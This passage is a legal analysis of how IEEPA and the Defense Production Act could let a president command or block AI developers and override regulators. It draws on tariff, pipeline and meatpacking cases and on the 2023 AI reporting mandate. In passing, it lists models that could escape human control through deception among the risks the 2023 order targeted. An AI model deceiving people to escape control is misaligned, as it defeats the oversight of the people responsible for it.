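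The president can block property or a transaction only if a foreign country or one of its nationals has "any interest" in it. Courts have read those words broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the Treasury keep the assets of the Global Relief Foundation frozen. The foundation was an Illinois charity that legally owned the money, but it meant to spend it on people abroad.

If there is a foreign interest in property, the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title lets the president investigate, block (during an investigation), regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit dealings in it. Those dealings include using the property, and running an AI system is a use of it. The president can also demand records and sworn reports. The president can confiscate property only if there are armed hostilities or an attack on the United States, and only from foreigners who took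 part or helped.

Congress exempted some things from the act, including personal communications that transfer nothing of value and "informational materials" in any format, such as films, CD-ROMs and news feeds. In 2020 Trump used IEEPA to ban TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, but a federal judge in Washington blocked its removal from app stores because the order probably violated both exemptions.

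An AI company could make the same argument for a chatbot with users abroad. The government could reasonably reply that several of the Treasury's sanctions programmes exempt only materials that already exist when the transaction takes place, whereas a chatbot writes each answer on request. It could also argue that a paid subscription transfers something of value, so it falls outside the exemption for personal communications. A finished file of model weights looks more like a CD-ROM, but courts have not settled whether it counts as informational material.

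A company that breaks an IEEPA order faces a civil penalty of up to $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control set the fixed amount (OFAC 2025), which still applies because the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 inflation adjustment (OMB, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). The second figure matters more for a large company, since going ahead with a forbidden $500 million contract could bring a $1 billion penalty. Anyone who breaks an order wilfully also risks a $1 million fine and up to 20 years in prison. Few executives would accept that risk while a court decides whether the order is lawful.

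### Why it is weak as an order to proceed

To order a company to stop an activity, the president needs only a statute that covers the company, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) often does. If the activity requires a licence, an order to proceed without one must also overcome the law that imposes that requirement.

Suppose the model board has not licensed a system and the president wants it running tonight for an allied government. The president could at least argue that IEEPA supports ordering the company to deploy it, because "direct" and "compel" are among the nine verbs and the ally's contract would supply a foreign interest. But the licensing law would still forbid the deployment, and IEEPA has no clause that lets the president suspend another statute. Congress has included similar clauses in other laws. Section 706 lets the president "suspend or amend" the FCC's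 rules, and the student-loan law that Biden relied on let officials "waive or modify" parts of other statutes, though the Supreme Court still struck down his plan.

The president's lawyers have one good counter-argument under section 1702(a)(3), which bars courts from holding a person liable for anything done in good faith in reliance on an IEEPA order. For example, a customer can't sue a bank for obeying an order to freeze the customer's account. The clause's wording isn't limited to banks or sanctions, so a developer could invoke it if the board sought fines for an unlicensed deployment.

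The board would answer that the immunity clause covers only directions issued under IEEPA, and that an instruction to break a licensing law isn't one. It could also ask a court to halt the deployment, since protection from liability is not a licence. The board's argument is probably stronger, but a company under pressure from the White House might decide that the clause gave it enough protection.

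### *Learning Resources v. Trump*

The tariff case tested how broadly a president can interpret the nine verbs. In early 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and claimed that the power to "regulate" imports let him tax them at any rate for any length of time. He changed the rates often. In April 2025 he raised one tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and the next day to 125%, which brought the total tariff on most Chinese goods to 145%.

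| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2025 | Trump orders tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China over drug trafficking |
| 2 April 2025 | Trump orders "reciprocal" tariffs of at least 10% on all trading partners |
| 28 May 2025 | The Court of International Trade rules against the tariffs; an appeals court suspends the ruling the next day |
| 29 May 2025 | A district judge in Washington also rules against them, but suspends his order so that the government can appeal |
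| 29 August 2025 | The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, agrees 7–4 that the tariffs are unlawful, and leaves them in place for a further appeal |
| 5 November 2025 | The Supreme Court hears the case |
| 20 February 2026 | The Supreme Court rules 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs |

Judges suspended each of the earlier rulings, so the government kept collecting the tariffs for almost nine months after the first court found them unlawful.

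All six justices in the majority relied on the text. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that IEEPA doesn't mention tariffs or duties, and that no earlier president had used it to impose any. The government had argued that a power to ban imports must include the milder power to tax them. The Court replied that a tax differs from a ban "in kind, not degree". The model board's lawyers could borrow this reasoning to argue that a power to forbid or compel a transaction doesn't include the different power to excuse a company from an act of Congress.

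The ruling left the president's ordinary blocking power intact. The justices described the Act's verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and declined to set the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

The majority split over the major questions doctrine, under which judges require clear authorisation from Congress before accepting that a statute grants a power of vast economic and political significance. Chief Justice Roberts applied the doctrine and refused to exempt emergency statutes from it, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought that ordinary interpretation was enough to decide the case.

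A regulator's lawyers therefore can't cite the case as a majority holding on the major questions doctrine, but a majority of the justices may still accept a major questions argument. As Gorsuch noted, the three dissenters had joined earlier major questions decisions. They argued that the doctrine should not apply in the same way to foreign affairs. That objection would carry less weight in a dispute over a domestic AI licence, so a president's lawyers have a strong reason to present an AI crisis as a foreign one.

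Justice Kavanaugh's dissent, which Justices Thomas and Alito joined, relied on history as well as text. His main example, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, was a 10% tariff that President Nixon imposed under IEEPA's predecessor, which had the same wording. A court upheld that tariff. The majority answered that one limited ruling from an intermediate court had not settled what the words meant.

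Kavanaugh also predicted that the decision might not constrain presidents much, because other laws allow tariffs. He was mostly right. On the day of the ruling, Trump announced a 10% tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which no president had used. It took effect at 12:01 a.m. on 24 February, when customs officers stopped collecting the old tariffs, according to White & Case's *Trump Administration Imposes 10% Section 122 Tariff*.

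The replacement had limits that Trump's reading of IEEPA lacked, including a maximum rate of 15% and a maximum duration of 150 days. When it expired on 24 July, the administration imposed tariffs of 10 to 12.5% on dozens of economies under Section 301 of the same Act, as Xinhua's *U.S. to impose new tariffs under Section 301 investigations* (2026) reported. Section 301 requires an investigation and published findings. The Section 122 tariff ran into trouble in court as well. The trade court ruled in May that it exceeded the president's authority, and the government has appealed, according to James (2026), in *Trump’s Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit. Will Americans benefit?*

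The government had refunded more than $100 billion in tariffs to importers by August 2026, according to CBS News' *How consumers can get a refund for Trump tariffs*. But an AI company that lost a year of foreign sales to an unlawful blocking order would have paid no duties that the government could refund, and its customers might have chosen a competitor by then.

### The bulk-power emergency

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is an independent regulator with five members. It approves the reliability standards that utilities must follow for the high-voltage grid, including standards on cybersecurity and supply chains. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation drafts these standards.

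On 26 August 2026 Trump used IEEPA to impose separate controls on the same grid. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) covers foreign-made equipment such as transformers, inverters and control systems, which might contain hidden means of remote access. The Energy Secretary can prohibit a purchase or installation after finding that the supplier has ties to a listed country or other hostile entity and that the deal poses an undue risk. The Secretary must consult the Secretaries of War, Commerce and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence, but the order doesn't mention FERC.

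Under the bulk-power system executive order, a utility can meet every standard that FERC has approved and still lose the right to buy a transformer. The order's prohibitions apply despite any earlier contract, licence or permit, unless a statute provides otherwise. The order doesn't relax FERC's standards, so a utility gets no exemption if removing a device would put it in breach of one, although the Secretary must consider reliability before requiring the removal. Morgan Lewis' *Bulk-Power System Executive Order Adds a New Grid Supply Chain Compliance Layer* (2026) accurately describes the order as an addition to existing compliance requirements.

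Two features of the order would matter to an AI developer. A foreign company's interest in a supply contract counts as a foreign interest, so the order covers almost any imported equipment. The Secretary can also impose conditions on equipment that a utility installed before the order, or require its removal. This second power is easier to challenge, because IEEPA still requires a foreign interest and a utility that has paid for a transformer owns it outright. The government would probably have to show a continuing foreign interest, such as a foreign maintenance contract.

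The Energy Department has until 24 December 2026 to publish any rules it needs. The details matter because, according to projectfinance.law's *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, Trump's earlier order of 1 May 2020 immediately banned equipment from foreign adversaries but left unclear what the ban covered.

### Seventeen years of export controls

Presidents have also used IEEPA to keep an entire licensing system running. The Commerce Department decides which sensitive goods and technologies companies may export, and for decades it did so under the Export Administration Act of 1979. Congress wrote that law to expire and repeatedly failed to renew it on time. In August 2001, days before the law lapsed again, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency over the threat from uncontrolled exports and used IEEPA to keep the existing regulations in force. Earlier presidents had done the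 same during shorter gaps.

Bush and his successors renewed that emergency every year. Commerce went on issuing and refusing licences much as before until 13 August 2018, when President Trump signed a permanent replacement, the Export Control Reform Act. Export controls, including the letter that took two AI models offline in June 2026, no longer require a declared emergency.

The arrangement caused little controversy, mainly because Congress wanted the controls to continue, but a president could build a similar one for AI services sold abroad. IEEPA lets a president act through licences, so the Commerce Secretary could run a licensing system for these services without any new law, and annual renewals could keep it going for decades. Commerce could then refuse foreign sales of a system that the model board had approved, though it could not grant the board's licence itself.

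The 2018 law also repealed two sections of the old Act that still define the limits of IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. The exemption doesn't cover exports controlled under those sections, so lawyers can now dispute whether today's export controls limit it at all. The answer might decide whether a president could use IEEPA to stop a developer from publishing model weights.

### Which AI activities are foreign enough

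Sales to overseas users are the easiest to block. Each subscription is a contract with a foreign national, so the president could prohibit all of them, or only those in one country, subject to the argument about informational materials. American users would keep their access unless the company had no reliable way to tell them apart from foreign users. Biden's 2023 AI order relied on a similar foreign link when it called for a rule requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models.

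A company's foreign staff give the president less power to intervene. A foreign researcher has an interest in their salary and perhaps in some shares, and the president could forbid the company to pay them. To halt a training run on this basis, the government would have to show that the researcher also had an interest in the model. Employment contracts normally prevent this by assigning the work to the employer.

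If a foreign state's fund owns 5% of a developer, the president can clearly block dealings in those shares. It is less clear whether the president can block the developer's own operations, because shareholders don't own a company's computers or models. The government could cite the Global Relief case and argue that the fund benefits from everything the company does. But the Treasury automatically treats a company as blocked only if people under sanctions own at least half of it. A president who used a 5% stake to stop a training run would be asking a court to go well beyond that practice.

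The president mostly cannot use the Act to block a purely domestic training run, with American staff and investors and no users abroad. The developer probably buys chips made in Taiwan, so the president could hold up the next delivery by treating the supply contract as a foreign interest, as in the bulk-power order. That approach probably would not reach chips the company has already paid for and installed. The threat would also have to come from abroad, which would be hard to argue if an American system became dangerous during training in an American data centre. To command that developer, a president would need a statute that does not require a foreign interest or threat, and the obvious candidate is the Defense Production Act.

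## How Defense Production Act orders work and when they override regulators

The Defense Production Act applies to purely domestic companies, and for most purposes a president can use it without declaring an emergency. The Justice Department concluded in 1982 that the Act "is not an 'emergency' statute". *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026), an opinion from the department's Office of Legal Counsel, relies on the same view. Executive agencies follow the office's legal opinions. The president's use of the Act must instead be connected to national defence, which Congress has defined broadly.

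Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four of the Act's seven titles expire in 1953, including the one on requisitioning property. A president can no longer use the Act to take over a company, as Truman might have tried to do with the steel mills, but can still tell its owners which work to do first.

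### The three remaining titles

Title I lets the president put some contracts ahead of others and direct how companies use materials, services and facilities. Title III lets the president help companies expand through loans, guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Title VII defines the Act's terms, lets the president collect information from industry, and contains the liability protection in section 707. If the president finds a possible threat to national defence, Title VII also lets competitors make voluntary agreements with some protection from antitrust law. Trump made that finding for munitions in June 2026, in a memorandum quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

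Many recent announcements about the Act concern Title III. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) describes plans to give refineries up to $150 million. EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on oil that authorises the War Secretary to use purchasing and financial tools but names no projects. A refinery that receives a subsidy still needs a permit, so most conflicts with regulators arise under Title I.

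"National defense" now covers military and energy production, homeland security, space, stockpiling, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Levin (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, told Congress that lawmakers had widened the definition over time and separately designated energy as a strategic and critical material. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that both parties now use the Act to subsidise industries they favour. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) provides evidence for this, listing clean energy technologies among Biden's uses of the Act and natural gas among Trump's.

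### A rated order from issue to delivery

A rated order is a contract or order that a company must put ahead of its other work. Suppose the Army needs 500 generators from a company that is busy with other customers. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, the process has four steps:

1. The Army issues the order with a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the company must follow the regulations. Most such orders have a DO rating. A few urgent programmes have a DX rating, which outranks DO, and both outrank unrated work.
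2. The company accepts or rejects the order in writing within 15 working days, or 10 for a DX order. An order for emergency preparedness can set a deadline as short as six hours.
3. If the company accepts, it reschedules other work as necessary to deliver on time. It can't charge the Army more because the order is rated.
4. The company passes the rating to its suppliers, who must then give priority to the parts for those generators.

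Acceptance is the default under 15 C.F.R. 700.13. A company must reject an order that it can't fill by the required date, and must offer the earliest date it can meet. It must also reject an order that would disrupt orders of equal or higher rating that it has already accepted. Otherwise it may refuse on only five grounds:

- The buyer won't meet the company's usual terms of sale or payment.
- The company doesn't supply the item or perform the service.
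- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years.
- The buyer makes the item itself and isn't the US government.
- Filling the order would violate another Commerce Department rule or order under the DPA or related laws.

The listed grounds for refusing an order don't include lacking a licence from another regulator. A company could argue that it doesn't "supply" something it can't lawfully sell, but the regulations don't settle whether that argument works. The company can ask the Commerce Department for an exception, though it normally has to comply while it waits.

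Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order risks a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Those penalties are far smaller than IEEPA's, and a large company could easily afford the fine. The government's stronger remedy is to ask a court to order compliance, because a company that still refuses can then be sanctioned for contempt.

### Priority, compelled acceptance and allocation

The generator order involves two of Title I's three powers. Priority moves the Army's order ahead of other customers' orders. Compelled acceptance requires the company to take the contract if the president finds the company capable of doing the work.

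Allocation is broader because it doesn't need a contract. The president can direct how a company uses or distributes materials, services and facilities, and under Commerce's regulations, an allocation order can require a company to act or refrain from acting. The government rarely uses allocation, but in April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep scarce masks and gloves from leaving the country.

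Before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The president must also find that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without disrupting normal distribution enough to cause appreciable hardship. An ordinary rated order to one supplier doesn't require these findings, because it doesn't control the market as a whole.

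A separate clause lets the president use priorities and allocations to maximise domestic energy supplies, after making other findings. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the civilian-market limit doesn't apply here, because the clause begins with the words "notwithstanding any other provision" of the Act. The office also disclaimed any contrary suggestion in its 2021 advice.

The office also thinks courts probably can't review a finding that an order is necessary under the general Title I power, because the Act leaves the matter to what the president "shall deem necessary or appropriate". Even if that is right, a court can still decide whether the order is actually a priority or an allocation.

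### Section 707

Obeying a rated order can cause a company to break contracts with other customers or violate other laws. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4557) protects the company from "damages or penalties" for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with a rule, regulation or order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

On the narrow reading, section 707 protects a company only against customers whose orders it delayed. The Justice Department argued for that reading in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), in which chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under the Act wanted the government to repay what they had spent settling with veterans. The Supreme Court refused because section 707 provides immunity, not repayment, and it left open how far the immunity extends. The section's heading in the Code refers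 to invalid regulations and to discrimination against priority orders, which gives the narrow reading some support, though courts give headings little weight.

The broad reading takes the words "any act" literally. *Defending the Producers* argues that section 707 should protect manufacturers from product liability claims when the government compels them to produce. The Office of Legal Counsel now says the section also protects against regulators' penalties and punishment for contempt of court, including imprisonment.

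| Consequence for the company | Narrow reading | Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| A customer sues over a delayed order | Protected | Protected |
| An injured person sues | Not protected | Protected |
| A regulator imposes a fine | Not protected | Protected |
| A court punishes contempt | Not protected | Protected |
| A court orders the company to stop | Not protected | The text doesn't cover it, but the court would struggle to enforce its order |

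The broad reading fits the text better, but the word "compliance" limits it. A company can claim protection for what an order required, but a court could decide that the company could have complied with the order without breaking the law. For example, an Army order for generators by June doesn't require the company to disable its factory's smoke alarms.

### The meatpacking order of April 2020

By late April 2020, COVID-19 outbreaks had closed several large American slaughterhouses, some on the orders of state or local health officials. On 28 April Trump signed Executive Order 13917. He found that meat and poultry met the Defense Production Act's test for controlling the civilian market, delegated his Title I powers over them to Agriculture Secretary Sonny Perdue, and told him to keep plants running in line with federal safety guidance.

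Perdue never issued any plant an order under the Act. On 5 May he wrote to governors and companies, pressing for closed plants to reopen and warning that he could take further action. The Labor Department announced that its safety guidance gave state and local officials no authority to close plants. Many of the closed plants reopened within weeks.

Local health officials kept their legal powers, although they had reason to fear a fight with the federal government if they used them. In late August a county health department ordered a Foster Farms poultry plant in Livingston, California, to close after eight workers had died. The plant's main building stayed shut for about a week.

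Families of workers who had fallen ill sued Tyson Foods, one of the largest meatpackers. The Office of Legal Counsel cites two rulings in Tyson's favour, including *Johnson v. Tyson Foods* (2022), in which a federal judge in Texas held that the president could use allocation to keep plants open and displace state injury claims. But later that year, in *Glenn v. Tyson Foods*, the federal appeals court that covers Texas found that the government had encouraged Tyson to stay open but had not ordered it to. The appeals court was deciding only whether such lawsuits belonged in federal court, but its finding still weakens the section 707 defence, which depends on the company having complied with an order.

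The Democratic-led House subcommittee on the coronavirus crisis reported in May 2022 that Tyson's lawyers had drafted a proposed executive order before Trump signed his. It also concluded that the industry's warnings of a meat shortage had little basis. The subcommittee had earlier counted at least 59,000 infections and 269 deaths among workers at the five largest meatpackers in roughly the first year of the pandemic.

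### The Sable pipeline order of March 2026

Sable Offshore operates an oilfield in federal waters off Santa Barbara, California, and the pipeline that carries its oil ashore. In 2015, under an earlier owner, the pipeline spilled more than 120,000 gallons of crude oil. A 2020 consent decree (a settlement that a court can enforce) required the state fire marshal's approval before the pipeline could restart.

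Sable itself requested the DPA order. On 12 December 2025 it wrote to the Energy Department, complained that California was blocking the pipeline with permit requirements and delays, and asked the department to override them. A company waiting for a regulator's approval can therefore try to bypass the regulator by requesting a DPA order.

The Office of Legal Counsel backed the plan on 3 March 2026. It accepted the facts in Sable's letter, which it could not verify. It argued mainly that a valid DPA order is federal law, which the Constitution places above state law, so the order overrides any state rule that makes compliance impossible. It also argued that an order could name particular state laws and direct Sable to disregard them.

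The hardest objection for the office is that "allocate" usually means to share out what already exists, whereas this order would compel production. The office answered that the Act also covers "services", defined to include work needed for production, and that Congress wanted to secure domestic energy. The definition helps the office's case, but the 1982 opinion that the office cites discussed making pipelines fulfill oil transport contracts, which is a smaller step than reopening a pipeline over a state's refusal. If judges applied the major questions doctrine, they might want clearer wording from Congress.

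On 13 March Trump signed Executive Order 14391, which delegated powers under the Defense Production Act to the Energy and Commerce Secretaries. The order linked those powers to his 2025 energy emergency, according to Law360's *Pipeline Company Told To Resume Operations Based On Trump’s Energy Order* (2026). The same day, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered Sable Offshore to restart. The Department of Energy blamed California's policies for leaving the region and US forces dependent on foreign oil in *Secretary Wright Directs Sable Offshore to Restore the Santa Ynez Unit* (2026). Sable restarted on 14 March, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Trump orders restart of California offshore oil transport* (2026).

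Oil was now flowing despite a 2025 state court injunction. Judge Donna Geck at first put off deciding whether the federal order overrode the injunction (Bloomberg Law, *Sable Pumps Oil as Court Order Barring Restart Remains in Place*, 2026). Later that spring she ruled that Sable still needed California's approvals, and she scheduled a hearing for 22 May on whether the company was in contempt (Particle News, *California judge rules federal order does not lift halt on Sable's pipeline*). In June a state appeals court upheld a separate injunction that the California Coastal Commission had won against work on the pipeline (Green, *Appeals Court Upholds California Coastal Commission Injunction Against Sable*, 2026).

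The federal court mostly sided with the US government. On 19 August Judge Stephen Wilson held that the DPA order overrides the enforcement of any state law that conflicts with Sable's ability to operate the pipeline. He refused California's request to shut the pipeline down and changed the consent decree to replace the fire marshal with a federal agency, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration. According to Farah (2026), in *Court allows Sable Offshore to keep carrying oil*, this change ended the state's veto, although the federal agency must enforce standards set by California's legislature. Wilson called the arrangement "unusual" but necessary.

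Yet he also found that Sable had broken the decree by restarting without state approval (Daily Journal, *Judge backs federal authority over Sable pipeline but fines company $1.45M*, 2026). The penalty of about $1.45 million covered each day from the restart until the ruling, according to Columbia Gorge News. That comes to roughly $9,000 a day, or 30 cents a barrel at the 30,000 barrels a day that the Department of Justice (2026) reported in May, which would hardly deter an oil company. But the Office of Legal Counsel had argued that section 707 would protect Sable from this kind of penalty, so the ruling suggests that the protection is narrower than the office claimed.

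California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Experts quoted in Law360's *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* couldn't recall a federal appeals court ruling on whether the Act overrides state regulation of energy projects. The state is also challenging the federal agency's June permit for two pipelines, according to Mealey's *Calif. Argues In 9th Circuit Petition* (2026).

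Support for a broad reading of the Act crosses party lines. Dodge and Tucker (2026), writing for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, describe the Sable order as overriding state regulators, but they have also written about using the Act to override state right-to-work laws, which limit unions' power to collect fees.

### When the regulator is federal

Wilson's ruling would help a president much less against the model board, because the Constitution places federal law above state law but doesn't rank one act of Congress above another. If a DPA order required a developer to deploy a system that the board hadn't licensed, the board could point out that its statute was newer and more specific. Like IEEPA, Title I has no clause that lets the president suspend other federal laws, and the "notwithstanding" wording in its energy clause sets aside only other parts of the DPA.

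Wilson could replace the fire marshal because the marshal's veto came from a consent decree, which, unlike a licensing statute, a judge can modify when circumstances change.

The president's best argument would rest on section 707, which doesn't distinguish between state and federal penalties. The Office of Legal Counsel has applied it to a consent decree that rests partly on federal claims. If a court accepted this argument, the board could not fine a developer for doing what a valid order required. The developer would still have no licence, as with IEEPA's immunity clause. A DPA order is therefore more likely to protect a company from penalties for disobeying the board than to make the deployment lawful.

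Neither the meatpacking case nor the Sable case tested this conflict, because federal agencies went along with the president. In 2020 the federal workplace safety agency promised to use discretion in enforcing its rules at meat plants. In 2026 the pipeline agency granted Sable a permit. If a board refused to cooperate, there would be little precedent for resolving the conflict.

An order to stop would not conflict with the licensing law, but the government would still have to show that restricting a licensed system was a genuine allocation for national defence.

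### Expiry and renewal

Most of the Act expires on 11 December 2026. Congress set that date in a temporary funding law, which Trump signed in early September. The law's text appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). By mid-November there was no sign of another renewal. The Act has lapsed before, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025.

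Section 707 doesn't expire with the rest, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes, so companies keep their protection for obeying earlier orders. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts, but according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, they can arguably still place new rated orders under rated contracts already awarded. The exception for existing commitments fits a contract better than a one-sided command like the Sable order, so a lapse could give California another argument.

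The main renewal bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to 30 September 2031 and narrow Title I. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate companion by August. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would let the president use Title I only to address a national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The text published by Congress would also limit control of a civilian market to one year, extendable by up to 180 days. It would delete the "notwithstanding" wording that the Office of Legal Counsel relied on for energy orders.

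The emergency requirement would restrict presidents less than it appears to, because many national emergencies are already in force. The Sable order, for example, could have cited the energy emergency. The bill would bring Title I under the National Emergencies Act's procedures, but it has no provision for conflicts between an order and a federal regulator's decision.

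## Using the Defense Production Act on frontier AI companies

The executive branch has turned to the Defense Production Act (DPA) twice to deal with frontier AI developers. In 2023 President Biden used Title VII, which lets the government collect information, to make developers report on their largest models. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use Title I, which lets the government command production, against Anthropic. It never carried out that threat but punished the company by other means.

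### The reporting mandate of October 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", and from anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster.

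The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly capable AI model with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples included models that help non-experts make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or escape human control through deception. Developers had to report, on an ongoing basis:

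- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected them from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held each model's weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and any safety measures the company had taken

Owners of computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order set the first reporting thresholds and let the Commerce Department change them. The department proposed changes in September 2024.

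| What triggered a report | Threshold in the 2023 order | Commerce's 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | More than 10^26 operations in total | The same |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in total | Left to a separate survey |
| Having a computing cluster | 10^20 operations a second, in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits a second | More than 10^20 operations a second, on one site or several, with links faster than 300 gigabits a second |

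Another part of section 4.2 relied on IEEPA and the 2015 emergency over foreign cyberattacks. In it, Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have to report such customers and check the identity of everyone who opened an account. Biden did not have to declare a new emergency for these rules or for the DPA reporting.

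On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the developers it had identified. It then drafted a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would notify Commerce every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those they planned for the next six months, and would have 30 days to answer Commerce's follow-up questions. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies met the thresholds and that complying would take a total of 5,000 hours a year.

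Some commenters wanted more. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), submitted for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, recommended a confidential channel for AI companies' employees and a registry of large collections of chips.

Commerce had not finalised the reporting rule by mid-November 2024, according to the entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. That ended the instruction to collect the reports but left the statutory power in place, so a later president could restore the mandate with another order.

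### How large a cluster the order covered

NVIDIA quotes a peak of 1,979 teraFLOPS, or 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second, for its H100 chip in a 16-bit number format that developers often use for training. At that speed, a cluster at the threshold would contain:

10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 chips

Running constantly at its peak, the cluster would reach the threshold for reporting a model in:

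10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data and for each other, so no company gets peak performance from them. At 40% of peak, the run would take 29 days.

The quoted peak also assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some calculations involving zeros. Without it, the speed halves, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page. Commerce's 2024 draft excluded sparsity, which would raise the count to about 101,000 chips in the 16-bit format. But the H100 works twice as fast in an 8-bit format, which brings the count back to 50,500. The draft referred to a cluster's theoretical maximum and didn't specify a number format, so the lower count is probably right.

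A 29-day run can start and finish between two quarterly reports. The six-month notice period would have covered most such runs, because companies usually plan them well ahead. But if a company decided on a run in late April and finished it in May, Commerce might not have learned of it until the report due on 15 July. Under the model board's statute, the company would need a licence before starting the run.

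### Whether Commerce used a survey power to regulate

The mandate's legal authority comes from the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, which lets the president require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony where necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the DPA. In 2003 Congress added that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Wilful refusal carries the same penalties as disobeying a Title I order.

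Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, notes that Republicans called the mandate "overreach". Their objection has some substance. Commerce's industry surveys usually cover matters such as employment, finances and supply chains, but here it sought quarterly reports, with no end date, on the dangerous abilities of commercial products. That looks a lot like the safety supervision that Congress had never enacted. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office in charge of the survey, made the objection easier to raise by describing the reports as vital for ensuring that AI models "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability".

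The reply is that Title VII exists to gather information, and Commerce used it only for that. The statute explicitly mentions reports and inspections. Commerce also gave a defence reason for each type of question. Manufacturers of aircraft, missile launchers and radar already use AI, so the government needs to know whether the best models are available, reliable and hard to hack, and what an enemy could do with them. Companies had to share the red-team results they had, but the mandate didn't require them to change their behaviour, and a company with alarming results could carry on training.

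The reply seems legally correct, at least for the January 2024 survey. The quarterly rule would have been more vulnerable to legal challenge, because an indefinite reporting duty is harder to describe as a study. No court ruled on either before Trump revoked the order.

### What the mandate achieved without a regulator

For a government that mainly wants to know who is training which models, the survey power is quick and easy to use. Commerce was collecting information from leading developers within three months of Biden's order. A new board would have needed an act of Congress, five nominations and Senate confirmation before it could request any information.

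But Commerce could do very little with the answers. Companies didn't need its permission to start a training run, and it couldn't order a particular safety test or stop a run that had gone wrong. If a company had reported a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the government would have needed another legal power to intervene.

The public would also have learned little. Title VII bars the government from disclosing information that a company has asked it to keep confidential, unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

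In its draft, Commerce also justified collecting the reports by arguing that the government must be ready to ensure that American models are available to the defence industry, a reason unrelated to restraining developers. The Pentagon pursued that availability in 2026 under a different part of the Act.

### The threat to Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop two. By January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

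On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an undisputed account of the meeting. Hegseth said that if Anthropic didn't agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the DPA to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

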